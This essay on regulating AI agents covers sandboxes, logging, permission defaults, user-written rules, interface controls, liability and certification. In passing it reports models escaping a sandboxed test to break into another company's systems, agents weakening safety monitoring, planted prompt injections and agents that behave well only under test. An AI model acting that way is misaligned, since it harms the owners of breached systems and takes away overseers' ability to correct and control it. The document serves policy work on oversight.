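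### Sandboxes, logs and the agent's own permissions

There is a strong case for requiring coding agents to run in a sandbox by default, because they can do much of their work on copies of files. A sandbox is less useful for an agent that manages a real inbox. An inspector can easily see that a sandbox is on, but needs specialists to test whether an agent can escape it. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped a sandboxed test and broken into the internal systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A law would also need a technical definition of a sandbox, or a maker could call any restricted folder a sandbox.

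Logging passes most of the tests easily. Users hardly notice it, so they have little reason to turn it off, and an inspector can check it by performing known actions and comparing them with the log. Logging doesn't prevent incidents by itself, but it could shorten the time they take to come to light, which is often months. The main drawback is the risk to privacy. A full record of an agent's work may contain the same messages the user wanted to protect, so the log would need a retention limit and protection from the agent.

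An agent should also be unable to widen its own permissions or weaken its monitoring. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Ordinary users would lose almost nothing, because they could still change the settings themselves. An inspector could tell the agent to give itself more access and see whether it succeeds.

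The rule is harder to implement than it sounds because a coding agent that can edit any file may be able to edit its own settings. The maker has to store those settings out of the agent's reach, and the owner of an OpenClaw installation could still undo that protection. The law should also limit how often an agent may ask for wider access during a task, since a maker can use its agent to pester people much as the banks used their sales staff.

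### Consumers and businesses

Consumers mostly choose settings for themselves, but an administrator can choose for thousands of employees. If the administrator leaves a default unchanged, it can apply to the whole organisation, as with dots on OpenAI's Enterprise plan.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Although 84% claimed to see how AI systems access their data, only 49% could audit every action an agent takes.

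Most respondents also agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they named their two main controls, only about a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to tighten permissions once they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes." Illumio sells security products, so it has an interest in this view. If he is right, inertia affects companies as well as consumers, and restrictive defaults would help both.

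A rule for businesses could require an administrator to keep logs and to set each agent's access before employees can use it. The administrator could then lock those settings, making them far less likely to be changed than consumer defaults. Consumers need limits that work without expert knowledge, such as keeping accounts unconnected by default and requiring approval for payments. A self-employed person who uses a consumer plan for clients' files falls between the two groups, but should probably get the consumer defaults.

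### A worked example

Combining some of Anthropic's figures for Claude Code shows how a default's effect depends on its strength and on how many people switch away from it. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions, a quarter of them in bypass mode. People catch 13.6% of the 750 that trigger a prompt, so 648 get through. All 250 in bypass mode also get through, for a total of 898. If automatic review checked every action and caught 89%, 110 would get through.

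In general, if *N* is the number of dangerous actions, *b* the share that occur in bypass mode and *c* the share that the default catches, then:

actions that pass = *N* × [*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)] = *N* × [1 − *c*(1 − *b*)]

The columns below show how many out of 1,000 pass under four catch rates. The 59.6% rate comes from Yan's participants who approved every action. The 19% rate comes from the deliberately vague tasks on which Claude Code's automatic review failed to stop 81% of the actions that went too far.

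| Share in bypass mode | Prompts, 13.6% caught | Prompts, 59.6% caught | Automatic review, 89% caught | Automatic review, 19% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 864 | 404 | 110 | 810 |
| 10% | 878 | 464 | 199 | 829 |
| 25% | 898 | 553 | 333 | 858 |
| 50% | 932 | 702 | 555 | 905 |

The comparison of 898 with 110 assumes that nobody leaves automatic review. If a quarter of use moved to bypass mode, 333 actions would pass. The total would stay below 898 until about 89% of use had moved.

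Rules on switching out of a default help only as much as the default itself works, so a regulator would gain very little from them if the default is weak. If prompts catch 13.6%, bringing the whole quarter back from bypass mode stops 34 more actions. If automatic review catches 89%, the same change stops about 222.

The last column reverses the ranking because attentive people do much better than automatic review on vague tasks. But these figures come from different people, agents and kinds of danger, so combining them gives only an illustration. The 25% is a share of real coding sessions, and nobody knows whether those sessions account for a quarter of dangerous actions. Some people use bypass mode in throwaway environments, where a destructive command does no harm. The formula also gives a deleted scratch file the same weight as a leaked inbox.

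It also holds *N* fixed, although an agent that never stops for approval will do more work and may attempt more dangerous actions. Access limits can reduce *N* directly. An agent cannot delete the records in a live database in any mode if it doesn't have the password. No study has measured how many dangerous actions such a limit would prevent.

### Rules that users write in advance

A law could let people write their own defaults, but the results of Yan's August 2026 experiment are discouraging. The 35 people who set rules for a simulated agent blocked 97 of 245 actions that went beyond the task (39.6%), while each of the other two groups blocked more than half.

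The weakness came mainly from the many "ask" rules, which sent 199 of the 245 actions back to the participants, who approved 133. "Never" rules stopped 31, and "allow" rules let 15 run. People who had written rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% among those asked to review every action.

Part of that gap exists because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, but this can't explain all of it. Of the 35 people, 31 chose "ask" for spending, and 19 of those 31 bought the lounge pass, compared with 11 of the 34 who had to approve every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

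Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but total time, including writing the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups were small, and assignment was not fully random because all late recruits went to the rule-writing group. The difference from automatic review was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

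"Never" was the option that worked. Ten people chose it for private data, and it stopped the agent from reading their bank transactions and messages, with no further prompts. A law might therefore limit the choices for the most sensitive access to "allow" and "never". Some people who would have preferred to be asked would then pick "allow", and nobody has tested how many.

Even a firm rule depends on software recognising which tools it covers. Yan built a program that uses an AI model to sort an agent's tools into categories such as spending and deleting. In simulations of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

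Another approach is to predict each person's preferences. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share, then built a model that predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 66.9% for people with no record of earlier choices. That may be good enough for suggestions users can correct, but as a legal default for new users it would be wrong about one time in three. An inspector also could not say in advance what any user's setting should be.

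### Regulating what the user sees

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that law should target the interface people use to supervise an agent. It examines 22 agent systems and identifies six designs that regulators could require.

- A visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions. It helps people catch mistakes, but the stated reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its decision, and too much detail overwhelms them.
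- Controls to interrupt the agent or take over. The maker has to decide what happens to a half-finished action, such as a booking that the agent has paid for but not confirmed.
- A "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as banks, in which the user must supervise and the agent collects less information. People may look at the screen without paying attention.
- Rules that users can write about how the agent acts and when it asks. The agent has to interpret vague rules correctly and reject any that would disable its safeguards.
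- A memory that users can inspect, correct and delete. A maker could comply and still bury it in a menu.
- A display that shows whether the agent is in a sandbox and whether the sandbox is working. Nobody has settled how to measure that, and a bad measure would give false comfort.

The best argument for this approach is that requiring a control forces companies to change the system behind it, since a stop button complies only if it stops the agent. Lawmakers have done this before, by requiring a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Many companies already offer some of these designs because they make agents easier to use. Feng and colleagues would still regulate them, so that a company can't remove them when the market or an experiment on its users favours another design.

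They recommend starting with designs that companies have little reason to offer, such as displaying a sandbox's condition. They also want regulators to test rules on real users, and outside evaluators to check that each control works. Cookie banners support this advice, because years of consent rules still produced screens that steered people towards "yes".

The approach is weakest when nobody is watching the screen. A dot can work overnight, and Reynar notes that people can message it through Slack or Teams, where OpenAI does not control the whole interface. Most of these designs also do not specify the starting permissions, so they would support a restrictive default but could not replace one.

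### Test results, liability and certification

A law could require a safety result instead of specific settings. For example, it could cap the share of planted prompt injections that succeed and let the maker choose how to meet the cap. Under such a law, Anthropic could have replaced its permission prompts as soon as it found something better, and a small company with a clever design could compete on equal terms.

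Regulators would have trouble choosing a test because results vary widely between tests. Automatic review in Claude Code missed 11% of planted commands, 17% of an earlier set of real cases and 81% of the overreach in vague tasks. Companies would prefer the first test because it gives the lowest miss rate. They could also train their agents for a known test, and an update could invalidate last month's result.

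*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring a more general property, an agent's agency, defined by how rigidly it keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without oversight and how persistently it pursues a goal. The method would estimate these traits from activity inside the AI model and adjust them with "agency sliders". Regulators could then require tests before release and set stricter limits on agency for sensitive uses, with an absolute ceiling for extreme risks. Measuring internal activity might catch an agent that behaves well only when it detects a test. But the method has no experimental results yet, and inspectors would need access to the model's internals.

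Liability would make companies pay for the harm their agents cause. Its main advantage is that it can protect people who have no settings to change, such as the gym customer who lost a place in a class. Makers know their products better than any regulator does, so they could choose the cheapest effective precaution. Boddy and Joseph add that insurers could charge more for riskier agents if they could measure the risk.

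Compensation comes after the damage, however, and cannot make a leaked message private again. Victims would have to find out what happened and prove who caused it, even though the AI model, the agent and the settings may each come from someone different. Nandakumara told Zorz that the organisation that switches on an agent is responsible for it, while Genasci Smith and colleagues would place duties on both the developer and the company that offers the agent to users.

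Genasci Smith and colleagues want a duty of loyalty, which would require companies that offer agents to serve the user's interests within the task. The duty addresses conflicts of interest, which no access setting can solve. A shopping agent could ask before every purchase and still recommend the product that earns its maker the most. Their example is Alexa for Shopping, which does not tell users how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. The duty would do little for security on its own, because a loyal agent can still misread a request or be manipulated by a prompt injection.

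Under certification, an outside body would check an agent against a standard before the agent received some benefit. The AI AGENT Act's registry would work similarly, with access to large platforms as the benefit, which would give makers a reason to seek approval. The FTC could update its standards without new legislation.

Certification could also cover defaults that users never see. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools, without a built-in authorisation mechanism. Later versions added one but left it optional, and Genasci Smith and colleagues report that developers have implemented it unevenly. Certification could make the mechanism mandatory.

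The cost of an assessment would fall hardest on small developers and volunteers like those behind OpenClaw, who may be unable to pay it. Large companies could then use the standard to keep rivals out. Agents also change so often that a certificate might describe a version nobody uses anymore. Users could trust the label too much, just as they may treat a default as expert advice.
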